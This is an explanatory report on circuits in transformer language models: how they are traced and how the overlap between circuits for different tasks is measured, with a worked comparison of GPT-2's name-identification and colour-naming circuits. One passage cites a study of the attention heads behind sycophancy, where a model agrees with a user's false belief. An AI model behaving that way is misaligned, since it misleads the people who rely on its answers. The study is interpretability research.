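# Shared components among the circuits of a language model: what different tasks reuse and what they do not

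## What a circuit is and what it means for two tasks to share one

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that is enough to produce one behaviour. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. This report covers circuits in language models, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a probability for every token that could come next. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the best-known circuits, made up of 26 parts of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Together, these parts complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers have since found circuits for making verbs agree with their subjects, matching capitals to countries and many other small skills.

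Each such study explains one behaviour. Whether these explanations add up to an understanding of the model depends on how much the circuits have in common. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) opens by noting that if a model used separate components for every task, a circuit for each task would be no easier to understand than the whole network. The hope is that a modest number of components recur, so that what is learned about a component in one task also applies in the next. Too much reuse would also be a problem because, as Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a circuit that appears for any task explains little about how the model performs a particular one.

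### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the usual way of analyzing them goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, which begins as a representation of the token itself. In each layer, the model's components take the current vector as input, compute something from it and add the result back in. The stream is a running sum that does no processing of its own, and it is the only channel through which one component's output reaches another.

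The two kinds of component are attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. An attention head moves information from one position to another. At the final "to" of the Mary-and-John sentence, for example, a head may put most of its weight on "Mary" (it "attends" to Mary), take part of what the stream holds there and add it to the stream at "to". The head computes where to attend and what to carry over separately, using different weights. The heads of one layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so researchers can study or remove a single head. An MLP block transforms the contents of each position without access to the others, and consists of thousands of simple units called neurons.

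Each component adds its output to a running sum, so what a head adds in layer 2 is still there in layer 11 unless a later component cancels it. A graph of the model therefore needs an arrow from every component to every component downstream of it. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP block, or 156 components in all. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 arrows in the model's graph, a number that is high partly because each head has three separate inputs. A circuit is a subgraph that still connects the input to the output.

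Researchers choose how finely to divide a model when they describe a circuit. The models that Li and Subramani study have between 234 and 1,188 components each, but splitting the MLP blocks into neurons gives between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons per model.

### What counts as a task

In circuit studies, "task" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. For Hanna and colleagues, a task consists of pairs of inputs, one clean and one corrupted, and a metric that measures which of the two the model is responding to. The Mary-and-John sentence is an example of indirect object identification, or IOI. Its corrupted version replaces the second "John" with a third name: "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". The grammar and length stay the same, but no name occurs twice, so nothing singles out Mary, and the model gives Mary and John roughly equal probability.

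The metric is the logit difference, which is Mary's logit minus John's. A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small across 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John.

The circuit that patching finds depends on the twin prompt that the original is compared with. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Comparing it with its Italian translation finds the parts that register the language, and may miss the parts that recall facts. In IOI, changing the second "John" to "Mary" reverses the answer and exposes the components that track which name is correct, while changing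 it to "Sally" also exposes those that detect a repeated name.

The measurements don't detect a component that does the same thing on both prompts in a pair, so two tasks may both depend on it even though neither circuit contains it.

### From interventions to a circuit

The crudest way to test whether a component matters is to ablate it, which means replacing its output with something uninformative and measuring how far the metric falls. Zero is the simplest replacement, but it is arbitrary, because later components may depend on an output that is typically far from zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros and instead used the component's average output over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a position holds a name, which is constant across the sentences, but removes which name it is. Li and Subramani ablate with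 zeros and report that their conclusions also hold with averages.

Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted sentence and stores every component's output, then runs it on the clean sentence but swaps in the stored output at a single head. If the logit difference drops towards zero, that head was carrying information that distinguishes the two sentences. The researcher can also insert a clean output into the corrupted run to see whether this restores the prediction "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour, corrupting one changes nothing, so that head looks irrelevant, but restoring either one repairs the behaviour. If the behaviour needs both heads, corrupting either one disrupts it, but restoring only one doesn't repair it. Wang and colleagues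 found redundancy of the first kind in GPT-2 small, where "backup" heads copy the name to the output only once the regular copying heads are removed.

Patching 32,491 connections one at a time is slow, and larger models have many more. Edge attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates all the effects at once from gradients. A gradient is a slope: it gives the change in the metric for a tiny change in what a component receives. For a connection from component u to component v, the estimate is

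(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and the corrupted sentence, L is the metric with its sign reversed, and ∇ᵥL is the slope of L at v's input. The weak point is that a slope can be flat at the clean sentence and steep a little further on, much as the ground is level right up to the edge of a cliff, and the method then scores an important connection near zero. Hanna and colleagues corrected for this by averaging the slope over several points on the way from the corrupted input to the clean one; five points were enough in practice. Their version, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), has become a standard tool, and several of the comparisons between tasks depend on it.

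What the scoring delivers is a ranked list, and nothing in the list marks the place where the circuit ends. Hanna and colleagues build circuits of increasing size, discard parts left with no incoming or outgoing connection, and test each circuit by corrupting everything outside it. The share of the model's performance that survives is the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

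Here m is the metric for the circuit, b the metric for the whole model on clean inputs and b′ the metric for the whole model on corrupted ones. If b is 3.56 and b′ is zero, a circuit that reaches 3.0 has a faithfulness of 0.84. They looked for circuits with 1 to 2 per cent of the connections and a faithfulness of at least 0.85. These targets are sensible, but they are a judgment call, since a larger circuit is generally more faithful but harder to read.

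Other groups use different cut-offs. Merullo and colleagues keep the top 2 per cent of heads at each stage of their analysis. Li and Subramani take the top K per cent of components for each input (with K at 1, 5, 10, 20 or 30), then keep those that recur in at least a chosen share of the inputs. For a model with 234 components, that means about two components per input at the strictest setting and seventy at the loosest. The same two tasks could easily look unrelated at the strictest setting and alike at the loosest. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing the metric or the method of corruption can also change which conclusions a patching experiment supports.

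### Three meanings of reuse

When a paper claims that a model "reuses" something across tasks, it may be talking about components, functions or whole procedures.

Reuse of components is the easiest to establish, because a program can count the heads that appear in both circuits, matching each by its layer and its place in that layer. The count doesn't show what a head does in each circuit. This is Li and Subramani's main objection to earlier work, which took shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm. A component may belong to two circuits only because the model needs it for everything.

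Two tasks can also use different components for the same function, which a count of shared heads would miss. The IOI circuit has two sets of heads that flag the second "John" as a repetition. One set attends directly to the first "John". The other consists of induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If one task used the first set and another used the second, both would detect repetition, but their circuits would share no heads at this step.

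It can be hard to decide whether two heads have the same function. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5 that look redundant. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) changed one token in passages where a run of at least two tokens repeated, so that only a single match remained. One head's average attention to the token that induction points to fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other's was still 0.43. The first head therefore specialises in long repetitions, while the second can handle short ones. Whether we count this as one function or two depends on how finely we describe it.

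Two tasks share a procedure when they go through the same steps in the same order, regardless of which components perform them. Merullo and colleagues compare IOI with a task about naming the colour of an object. In both tasks, GPT-2 medium detects a repeated word, steers attention, and then copies a word into the prediction. But different heads steer attention in each task, and they do it in opposite ways. In IOI they turn attention away from the wrong name, while in the colour task they supply information about the right object. The two tasks therefore share the whole procedure only if it is described coarsely enough to leave out this difference in the middle step.

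### One head, two unrelated jobs

Two circuits can also share a component for a reason unrelated to their tasks. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, typically as a direction in the space of its activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When all five features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When features were rare, it represented more than two, in directions that were no longer perpendicular. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in others, but rare features are seldom active together, so the benefit of representing more of them outweighs the interference.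 Superposition is one possible explanation of why single neurons and heads so often respond to unrelated things.

Head 2 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small contributes to two seemingly unrelated behaviours. Kissane and colleagues found a feature for each by training a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a layer's output into separate features. In text such as "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", the head raises the score of a digit that appeared earlier. Right after "pic.twitter.com/", it raises the scores of the random-looking characters that continue a link. To check this without the autoencoder, the researchers built a set of texts for each behaviour and ablated the heads of layer 10 one by one. Removing this head hurt prediction the most on both sets. A circuit for copying digits and a circuit for completing links would therefore both contain it, but the overlap would not be evidence that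 the two tasks use a common method.

The same group examined all 144 heads of the model and found only 14 whose ten most characteristic features were all closely related. This suggests that about 90 per cent of the heads have more than one role, though the figure is a rough estimate because it relies on human judgement of ten features per head.

Newer models have such heads as well. In *HeadVis*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) re-examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had connected with measuring the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, the head also links the two parts of a year split into "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". Its activations fall into distinct clusters for the three behaviours. A second head, known from work on multiple-choice questions, was also active in many other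 settings, but there it seemed to pick out and copy whatever content was about to become relevant. Luger and colleagues lean towards calling that a single function, but are not fully convinced. A comparison of circuits would count both heads as shared, but only the second would be a case of tasks drawing on the same ability.

A single feature can also be spread over several attention heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports that this was true of about a quarter of the attention units it extracted. In preliminary experiments described in *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found that tying each feature to a single head usually required two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. When a feature is spread over several heads, a strict cut-off for including heads in a circuit could keep one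 of these heads for one task and a different one for another. Comparing the circuits would then show two separate heads and miss the feature that the tasks share.

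## How the overlap between two circuits is measured

The simplest way to compare the circuits for two tasks is to count the units they share. This count is hard to interpret without knowing the circuits' sizes, since 15 shared heads would be a lot for two circuits of 20 heads and very few for two circuits of 200. Researchers therefore divide the count by another quantity, but which quantity they use varies between papers.

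### Counting shared units

For two circuits A and B, write |A ∩ B| for the number of units in both and |A ∪ B| for the number in at least one. Three ratios are in common use:

- intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index: |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|
- intersection over minimum (IoM): |A ∩ B| / (size of the smaller circuit)
- the share of B found in A: |A ∩ B| / |B|

Suppose the circuits for two tasks contain 20 attention heads each and have 15 in common. Together they contain 25 different heads, so the IoU is 15/25, or 0.60. The share of each circuit's heads that also appear in the other is 15/20, or 75 per cent, which makes the same overlap look larger. For circuits of equal size, a share of s corresponds to an IoU of s/(2 − s). Merullo and colleagues report a 78 per cent share of heads for IOI and the colour-naming task, which would be an IoU of about 0.64 if the two circuits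 were the same size.

The ratios differ more when the circuits differ in size. If a circuit of 10 heads lies entirely inside one of 40, the IoM is 1 but the IoU is only 0.25. A low IoU can therefore mean that two circuits share few components or that one contains the other. For this reason, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, report both ratios for the circuits of a small model they trained to edit strings of symbols. The weakness of IoM is that a very large circuit will contain most of any small one, whatever the tasks.

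All three ratios also depend on the cut-off the researcher chooses for each circuit and on the method used to find it. Li and Subramani found less agreement between two methods' circuits for the same task than between one method's circuits for two different tasks. A rank correlation avoids the cut-off, because it compares the order in which two sets of scores place every unit in the model. But most units hardly matter to either task, and their order can affect the correlation more than the order of the few that do. Hanna and colleagues had this problem when they compared fast estimates of each connection's importance with direct patching. Over all connections, the ranking from plain edge attribution patching agreed better with direct patching than the EAP-IG ranking did, yet EAP-IG often found the more faithful circuits. EAP-IG agreed better only among the top 50 or so connections, which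 determine whether a small circuit works.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Even two circuits picked at random can share some heads. If circuit A contains K of a model's N heads, each head in a randomly chosen circuit B has a K/N chance of also being in A. Two random circuits of K heads each therefore share K²/N heads on average. In the example, that is 20 × 20 / 384, or about one head, so 15 shared heads is more than 14 times the number expected by chance.

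The hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing items from a pool without putting them back, also gives the probability of each possible overlap. The probability that two random circuits of K heads share exactly k is

P(k) = C(K, k) · C(N − K, K − k) / C(N, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up the probabilities for 15 or more shared heads gives far less than one in a billion. Hanna and colleagues use this test and count an overlap as significant if the probability is below 1 per cent.

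The ratio of observed overlap to the overlap expected by chance depends on the size of the model. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) tests whether the heads behind sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) also matter when a model judges whether a statement is true. It takes the top √N of a model's N heads for each task, so about one shared head is always expected by chance. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the two tasks share 13 of their top 15, or 12 times chance. In Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120, they share 57 of their top 72, or about 56 times chance. The ratio is more than four times as high in the larger model, even though the share of top heads in common is lower (79 per cent against 87). Pandey therefore reports both the share and the ratio.

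Circuit size also affects how to interpret an IoU, because larger circuits overlap more by chance. Two random circuits that each hold 1 per cent of a model's units have an expected IoU of about 0.005. At 10 per cent it is about 0.05, and at 30 per cent about 0.18. The largest circuit that Mondorf and colleagues found holds 39 per cent of the model's units, and two random circuits of that size would have an expected IoU of about 0.24. An IoU of 0.24 would be far above chance for two circuits that each held 1 per cent.

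These calculations assume that every head is equally likely to enter a circuit, which is rarely true. Suppose both 20-head circuits sit in the same five layers, each with four heads per layer, and each layer has 16 heads. Two random picks of four from 16 share one head on average, so the overlap expected by chance is now five heads instead of one. To account for this, a researcher can repeatedly shuffle the head labels within each layer and record the overlap after each shuffle. This randomizes which heads are in each circuit but keeps the number per layer the same. Pandey ran 10,000 such shuffles on each of eight models, and the overlap between the circuits for sycophancy and judging truth was far larger than their distribution across layers could explain.

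A harder problem is that some components appear in nearly every circuit. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks. When Li and Subramani took the top 10 per cent of these components for each IOI sentence, or about 24, an average of 22 were MLP blocks. Any two circuits of 24 components that each contain 22 of the 26 blocks must share at least 18 of them, so their IoU is at least 0.6 whatever the tasks are.

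Heads can also be useful for many tasks, and shuffling within layers doesn't correct for this. The best remedy is to measure the overlap between tasks with no obvious connection. When Pandey replaced the truth-judging task with controls on sentiment and topic, the overlap with sycophancy was still four to seven times chance. An overlap of five times chance between two related tasks would therefore pass the hypergeometric test easily, but it wouldn't be evidence that the tasks share heads because they are related.

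### Shared components and shared connections

Researchers can also compare circuits by their connections, or edges, instead of their components, or nodes. Two circuits can have the same nodes but different edges. Suppose both contain heads 1, 2 and 3. In one circuit, head 1 feeds head 2, which feeds head 3. In the other, heads 1 and 2 each feed head 3 directly. The node IoU is 1, but the circuits share one of the three distinct edges, so the edge IoU is 0.33.

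Edge IoUs are usually much lower than node IoUs, and the two aren't directly comparable. A model has far more connections than components, so chance overlap between edges is tiny. Two random circuits of 300 connections in GPT-2 small would share about 3 of the model's 32,491, for an IoU below 0.005. An edge IoU of 0.05, though small, is about ten times what chance predicts.

Both kinds of IoU give every unit the same weight, although removing one connection can disable a circuit while removing fifty others makes no difference. Hanna and colleagues suggest weighting each edge by its importance score. Using this measure would require researchers to publish the scores along with their circuits.

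### Running one task's circuit on another task

A more direct approach is to test whether the circuit for one task can perform the other. The researcher calculates faithfulness as before, but keeps circuit A intact while the model works on task B:

cross-task faithfulness of A on B = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the score on B's metric with only A's circuit intact, and b and b′ are the full model's scores on B's clean and corrupted inputs. The result is 1 if A's circuit does task B as well as the full model, and 0 if it does no better than the full model does on corrupted inputs. Hanna and colleagues then divide by the faithfulness of B's own circuit, so that 1 means A's circuit does task B as well as B's own circuit does.

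Unlike IoU, cross-task faithfulness is asymmetric, since the circuit for task A may be enough for task B even if B's circuit is not enough for A. Larger circuits also tend to score higher, a weakness this measure shares with counts of shared units. In the extreme case, a "circuit" made up of the whole model is perfectly faithful to every task.

An intermediate score can mean different things for different tasks. In IOI, GPT-2 small has almost no preference between the two names when given the corrupted sentence, so a circuit with no preference scores about 0. Hanna and colleagues also use a gender bias task, in which the model tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she". The corrupted prompt replaces "nurse" with "man", which produces a strong preference for "he". The average logit difference is 0.88 on the clean prompts and −3.22 on the corrupted ones. A circuit with no preference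 for either pronoun therefore scores 3.22/4.10, or 0.79. This score looks high, but it means only that the circuit lacks the preference for "he" that the model shows on the corrupted prompts.

For tasks with longer answers, the faithfulness score also depends on which output positions are counted. Mondorf and colleagues use a different formula, based on how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's, with 1 again meaning a perfect match. When they ran the circuit for copying a string on a task that swaps the first and last symbols, it scored 0.64 over the whole output. But copying and swapping give the same symbols everywhere except at the two ends. On the positions where the correct answers differ, the circuit kept copying and scored 0.01.

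### Overlap without faithfulness in GPT-2 small

Before 2024, researchers often judged an automatic method for finding circuits by how well its results overlapped with circuits that people had worked out by hand. Hanna and colleagues tested whether that was safe. Besides IOI and gender bias, they used four tasks that GPT-2 small can manage:

- Greater-Than: continuing "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41
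- Capital–Country: continuing "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania"
- subject–verb agreement: continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb
- Hypernymy: naming the category in phrases such as "diamonds, and other"

For IOI, the smallest circuit from plain edge attribution patching that included at least 90 per cent of the components in the manually found circuit had a faithfulness of 0 per cent, despite this high overlap. The corresponding circuit for Greater-Than had a faithfulness of only 51 per cent.

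Subject–verb agreement shows how this can happen. The behaviour depends on the connection from the input to the first-layer MLP, but plain edge attribution patching scored that connection too low. Many of the heads it selected then had no incoming connection within the circuit, so they received only corrupted input and had to be discarded. At 100 and 200 connections, nothing was left. At about 250, the circuit overlapped more with the direct-patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did, but it performed far worse.

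These results compare different circuits for the same task. To see whether overlap is a better guide when comparing circuits for different tasks, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit for each task with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and ran it on the other tasks. They added three tasks to get some pairs whose circuits were likely to work on each other's tasks: Greater-Than with prices instead of years, Greater-Than with a sequence of numbers, and Country–Capital, which reverses Capital–Country.

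Every pair of tasks had a node IoU of at least about 0.25. The three versions of Greater-Than had node IoUs of 0.6 or more with one another, and the two capital tasks also overlapped heavily. Edge IoUs were often between 0.05 and 0.15, but about 0.4 within these two groups. Cross-task faithfulness was high within both groups and close to zero for most other pairs.

Node IoU correlated with cross-task faithfulness at 0.86 and edge IoU at 0.83, and a straight-line fit from node IoU accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in faithfulness. These results appear to support the use of overlap, but much of the fit comes from cases that are easy to predict without a regression, because nearly identical circuits can stand in for each other and nearly separate ones can't.

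Intermediate values of node IoU don't reliably predict whether one task's circuit will work on another task. Capital–Country and Hypernymy have a node IoU of 0.58, perhaps because both involve looking up a property of a word. The Hypernymy circuit has a faithfulness of 0.61 on Capital–Country, but the Capital–Country circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.2 on Hypernymy. IoU can't capture this difference because it is symmetric. The price and sequence versions of Greater-Than have a similar node IoU, 0.64, and their circuits work well in both directions. The Hypernymy circuit's 0.61 is also less impressive than it looks, because the corrupted prompt in Capital–Country names a different capital, so a circuit with no preference between the two countries already scores 0.52.

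The difference in direction probably reflects size. The Hypernymy circuit is much larger than the others, and it is also moderately faithful on subject–verb agreement and gender bias. If size fully explained the difference, the share of one circuit found in the other should predict faithfulness better than IoU, because the share also depends on the direction of comparison. Hanna and colleagues found that the share captured how widely the Hypernymy circuit worked across tasks, but greatly overstated how similar some pairs were in practice, including Hypernymy and Greater-Than.

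The cross-task comparison covers nine simple tasks, three of them variants of each other, in one small model. Later results from a very different model, the string-editing model of Mondorf and colleagues, support the same conclusion. Its circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and shifting it by one place are among the most similar, with IoUs of 0.36 to 0.42, while most pairs fall between 0.20 and 0.30. Yet these circuits do worse on one another's tasks than many less similar pairs do. So moderate overlap is a reason to run the cross-task test but can't replace it.

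### Removing one task's circuit and testing another

Cross-task faithfulness measures whether one task's circuit is enough to perform another task. The other task may not need that circuit, since the model may have several ways to reach the answer. The cross-task ablation test checks whether it does by removing one task's circuit from an otherwise intact model and recording how much accuracy the model loses on each task.

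Li and Subramani summarise the outcome in a single number, the specificity gap:

specificity gap for A = (accuracy lost on A without A's circuit) − (mean accuracy lost on A without each other task's circuit)

Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of additions right, and 30 per cent after its addition circuit is removed, a loss of 60 points. If removing the circuits of five other tasks lowers its accuracy on addition by 15 points on average, the gap is 45 points, and the addition circuit contains something that addition needs and the other circuits mostly lack. If removing the other circuits lowers accuracy by 58 points on average, the gap is 2 points. The addition circuit is still as necessary as before, but the others are on average almost as necessary, so we learn little about addition in particular from finding it.

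A gap near zero has more than one possible cause. Removing any of the circuits may do great damage, as in the second case, or removing the task's own circuit may do none. Li and Subramani found the latter with IOI, where removing the neurons that recur across the task's examples left accuracy unchanged. The gap also vanishes if each removal on its own brings accuracy to zero, because further damage can't lower it. The individual losses therefore matter as much as the gap.

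Removing any large set of components does some harm simply because fewer remain. As a control, Li and Subramani remove random sets of components from outside the circuit, with the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks. They measure how necessary the circuit is by how much more accuracy the model loses when they remove the circuit than when they remove a random set, as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy. To see which components cause the damage, they also split each pair of circuits into the components that both contain and those that only one contains, and remove each group separately. If two tasks share general components but each also has its own specialised ones, removing the components exclusive to one task should harm that task but not the other.

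| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| IoU of components | How much two circuits have in common, relative to their combined size | Whether one circuit contains the other, or whether shared components do the same work in both |
| IoM, or the share of one circuit found in the other | Whether a small circuit lies inside a larger one | Whether this is due to anything more than the size of the larger circuit |
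| IoU of connections | Whether shared components are wired together in the same way | Whether the circuits share the connections that matter most |
| Overlap compared with chance or with unrelated tasks | Whether circuit size, layer or general usefulness could account for the overlap | What the shared components do |
| Cross-task faithfulness | Whether one task's circuit is enough to perform another task | Whether the full model relies on that circuit for the other task |
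| Cross-task ablation and the specificity gap | Whether a task depends more on its own circuit than on those of other tasks | Whether tasks that suffer together use the same method or only the same general-purpose components |

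## Identifying an indirect object and naming the colour of an object

Merullo and colleagues (2024) tested whether knowledge of one circuit helps explain a task that looks quite different. They compared IOI with a question about the colours of objects, which differs in grammar, content and kind of answer. In both tasks, though, the prompt contains several candidate words and the model has to repeat the right one.

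GPT-2 small does badly on the colour question, so the comparison uses GPT-2 medium, which has 384 attention heads, 16 in each of its 24 layers. The first step was to check that the IOI circuit from GPT-2 small also exists in GPT-2 medium.

### The IOI circuit, step by step

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by path patching, a refinement of activation patching. When a researcher patches a head with ordinary activation patching, the change reaches every later component, so the researcher can't tell whether the head affects the prediction directly or through other heads. Path patching lets the change reach only one chosen destination and holds the other attention heads at their original outputs. Wang and colleagues first used the logits as the destination to find the heads that contribute directly to the answer. They then used those heads as the next destination and worked back towards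 the input.

The circuit has three main steps. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the first step happens at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John". Induction heads, which also serve many other tasks, attend from there to the token just after the first "John", which previous-token heads have marked as following that name. Both types of head write the same information at the second "John", namely that the name has occurred before and at which position.

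The second step takes place at the final "to", where inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" and bring in the information that the name is repeated. This information enters the queries of the mover heads (a head's query is the part of its input that determines which tokens it attends to) and lowers their attention to "John". When Wang and colleagues patched this path, the mover heads' attention shifted back towards the first "John".

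In the last step, the mover heads attend to a name and raise its score. With "John" inhibited, they give most of their attention to "Mary", 0.59 on average. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

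The inhibition signal has two parts, one for the identity of the name to avoid and one for its position. Wang and colleagues separated them with sentences that reversed only one of the two, and found that position had the larger effect. This matters for reuse because a signal to avoid the first of two candidates would work equally well if the candidates were colours.

GPT-2 small also has two negative mover heads, which work against the right answer by lowering the score of the name they attend to. This may be a hedge that limits the training penalty when the model is confidently wrong. The whole circuit, which also includes previous-token heads and backup heads, has 26 heads and achieves 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference.

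IOI doesn't require as many parts as GPT-2's circuit has. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports that a one-layer model with two attention heads solved a symbolic version of the task perfectly. That model had nothing else to learn, whereas GPT-2 learned IOI as a by-product of predicting ordinary text. The size of GPT-2's circuit is consistent with the idea that most of its parts have other uses, but it may also reflect the greater difficulty of natural sentences.

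Merullo and colleagues found all the main kinds of head again in GPT-2 medium, but there the negative mover head, head 1 in layer 19 (19.1), helps the model. It attends only to the second "John" and lowers the score of "John". Patching it reduced the logit difference more than patching any other head. A mostly separate set of earlier heads controls where it attends, which may be why it can demote one name while the mover heads promote the other.

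### The colour circuit

Colored Objects is a simplified version of a task from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Each prompt mentions three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by a question about the colour of one of them. A similar question and its answer come first, to indicate that the reply should be a colour. On 1,000 such prompts, GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three objects' colours, but it was right only 49.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing among the three.

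Suppose the question is about the pencil. At the second "pencil", duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repetition and record where the word first occurred. Most of the important heads at this step are also important in IOI. At the end of the prompt, a group that Merullo and colleagues call content-gatherer heads attends to the question, especially to "pencil" and "color", and brings in information about which object the question concerns. This information enters the mover heads' queries and directs their attention to "blue", which they copy into the prediction. Two mover heads, 15.14 and 16.15, account for 28 and 13 per cent of the logit difference, and both are also important in IOI.

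Content-gatherer heads therefore have the same place in this circuit as inhibition heads have in the IOI circuit. To confirm their role, Merullo and colleagues stopped three of them from attending to the question. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent, roughly chance. When they did the same to three random heads from the same layers, accuracy stayed at 49.9 per cent on average. Blocking attention to "color" alone did not reduce accuracy, probably because the rest of the prompt already shows what kind of answer should follow.

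The inhibition heads are also active on this task, but they attend to all three colours and to the answer from the first question, with no preference for the wrong options. Their output is slightly harmful, since patching in their outputs from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1 to 3 per cent. Head 19.1 attends mostly to the first token of the prompt, which often indicates that a head is idle, and typically puts less than 5 per cent of its attention on the colours.

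### Twenty-five heads out of 32

Merullo and colleagues compared the circuits by keeping the top 2 per cent of heads at each stage of path patching, and found that the tasks shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78 per cent. They describe the difference as three inhibition heads and a negative mover head in IOI, and three content-gatherer heads in Colored Objects. Those seven heads and the 25 shared ones add up to 32, so the 78 per cent appears to be the intersection over union (IoU) of the two circuits.

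The paper doesn't use the term IoU, so this reading of the 78 per cent figure comes from arithmetic on its counts. On this reading, the IOI circuit has 29 heads and the colour circuit has 28, and the shared heads make up 86 per cent of the first and 89 per cent of the second. The IoU would be 0.64 only if 78 per cent were the share of each circuit's heads that also belong to the other. Two random sets of these sizes would share about two heads, so the observed overlap is roughly 12 times what chance would produce.

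The figure depends on a cut-off of 2 per cent, which Merullo and colleagues chose because it was the strictest threshold that still included the relevant heads for both tasks. They also say that they have no exact solution for measuring overlap.

The count also leaves out the MLP blocks, because the patching followed only paths between attention heads. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could no longer do IOI without the MLP blocks after the first layer. Including MLP blocks might raise or lower the overlap.

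### The control tasks

Merullo and colleagues traced circuits for two more tasks to check whether the 78 per cent overlap arose simply because GPT-2 medium uses the same heads for everything. The tasks were Greater-Than, in which the model completes a year with a later one, and world capitals, in which it continues phrases such as "The capital of France is".

The Greater-Than circuit has 18 components. It shares three induction heads with both the IOI and Colored Objects circuits, and it also shares mover head 14.14 with Colored Objects. The paper lists 14.14 among the main mover heads for IOI too, so the number shared with IOI could arguably be four as well. These heads bring the starting year to the end of the sentence, and MLP blocks then do most of the number comparison.

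The capitals circuit has 16 components. MLP blocks first build up information about France at the position of "France". Seven attention heads then attend to the country and raise the score of "Paris". Four of the seven are mover heads that also appear in both main circuits, and they are the only components the capitals circuit shares with either. Here they do more than copy, because "Paris" isn't in the prompt and they have to extract it from what the MLP blocks stored at "France".

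These overlaps of 17 to 25 per cent are not comparable with the 78 per cent. They are shares of the control circuit instead of IoUs, and half or more of each control circuit consists of MLP blocks, which the search for the other two circuits left out. The following table, calculated from the paper's lists, gives the share of each circuit's attention heads that also occur in the IOI and colour circuits.

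| Circuit | Attention heads | MLP blocks | Share of heads also in IOI | Share of heads also in Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 29 | not traced | – | 86% (25) |
| Colored Objects | 28 | not traced | 89% (25) | – |
| Greater-Than | 9 | 9 | 33% (3) | 44% (4) |
| World capitals | 7 | 9 | 57% (4) | 57% (4) |

The gap is narrower on this basis, but it remains. The control overlaps, measured as IoU between attention heads, are only about 0.09 to 0.13. They are still several times what chance predicts, which suggests that some induction and mover heads are useful for many tasks. Those heads probably also contribute to the overlap between IOI and Colored Objects, but they can't account for most of it.

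The choice of tasks also limits how far the 78 per cent overlap can be generalised to other circuits. Merullo and colleagues had studied Colored Objects before and noticed that it called for a strategy like that of the IOI circuit, picking one answer from a list of distractors. They selected the pair because it looked promising, so its overlap is probably well above that of two randomly chosen tasks.

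### Repairing the colour circuit

The inhibition heads are ineffective in Colored Objects, but if they work the same way as in IOI, making them attend to the wrong colours should turn the mover heads away from those colours. To test this, Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours at the end of the prompt. They did not intervene on any other heads.

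Accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent, and changing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1 per cent.

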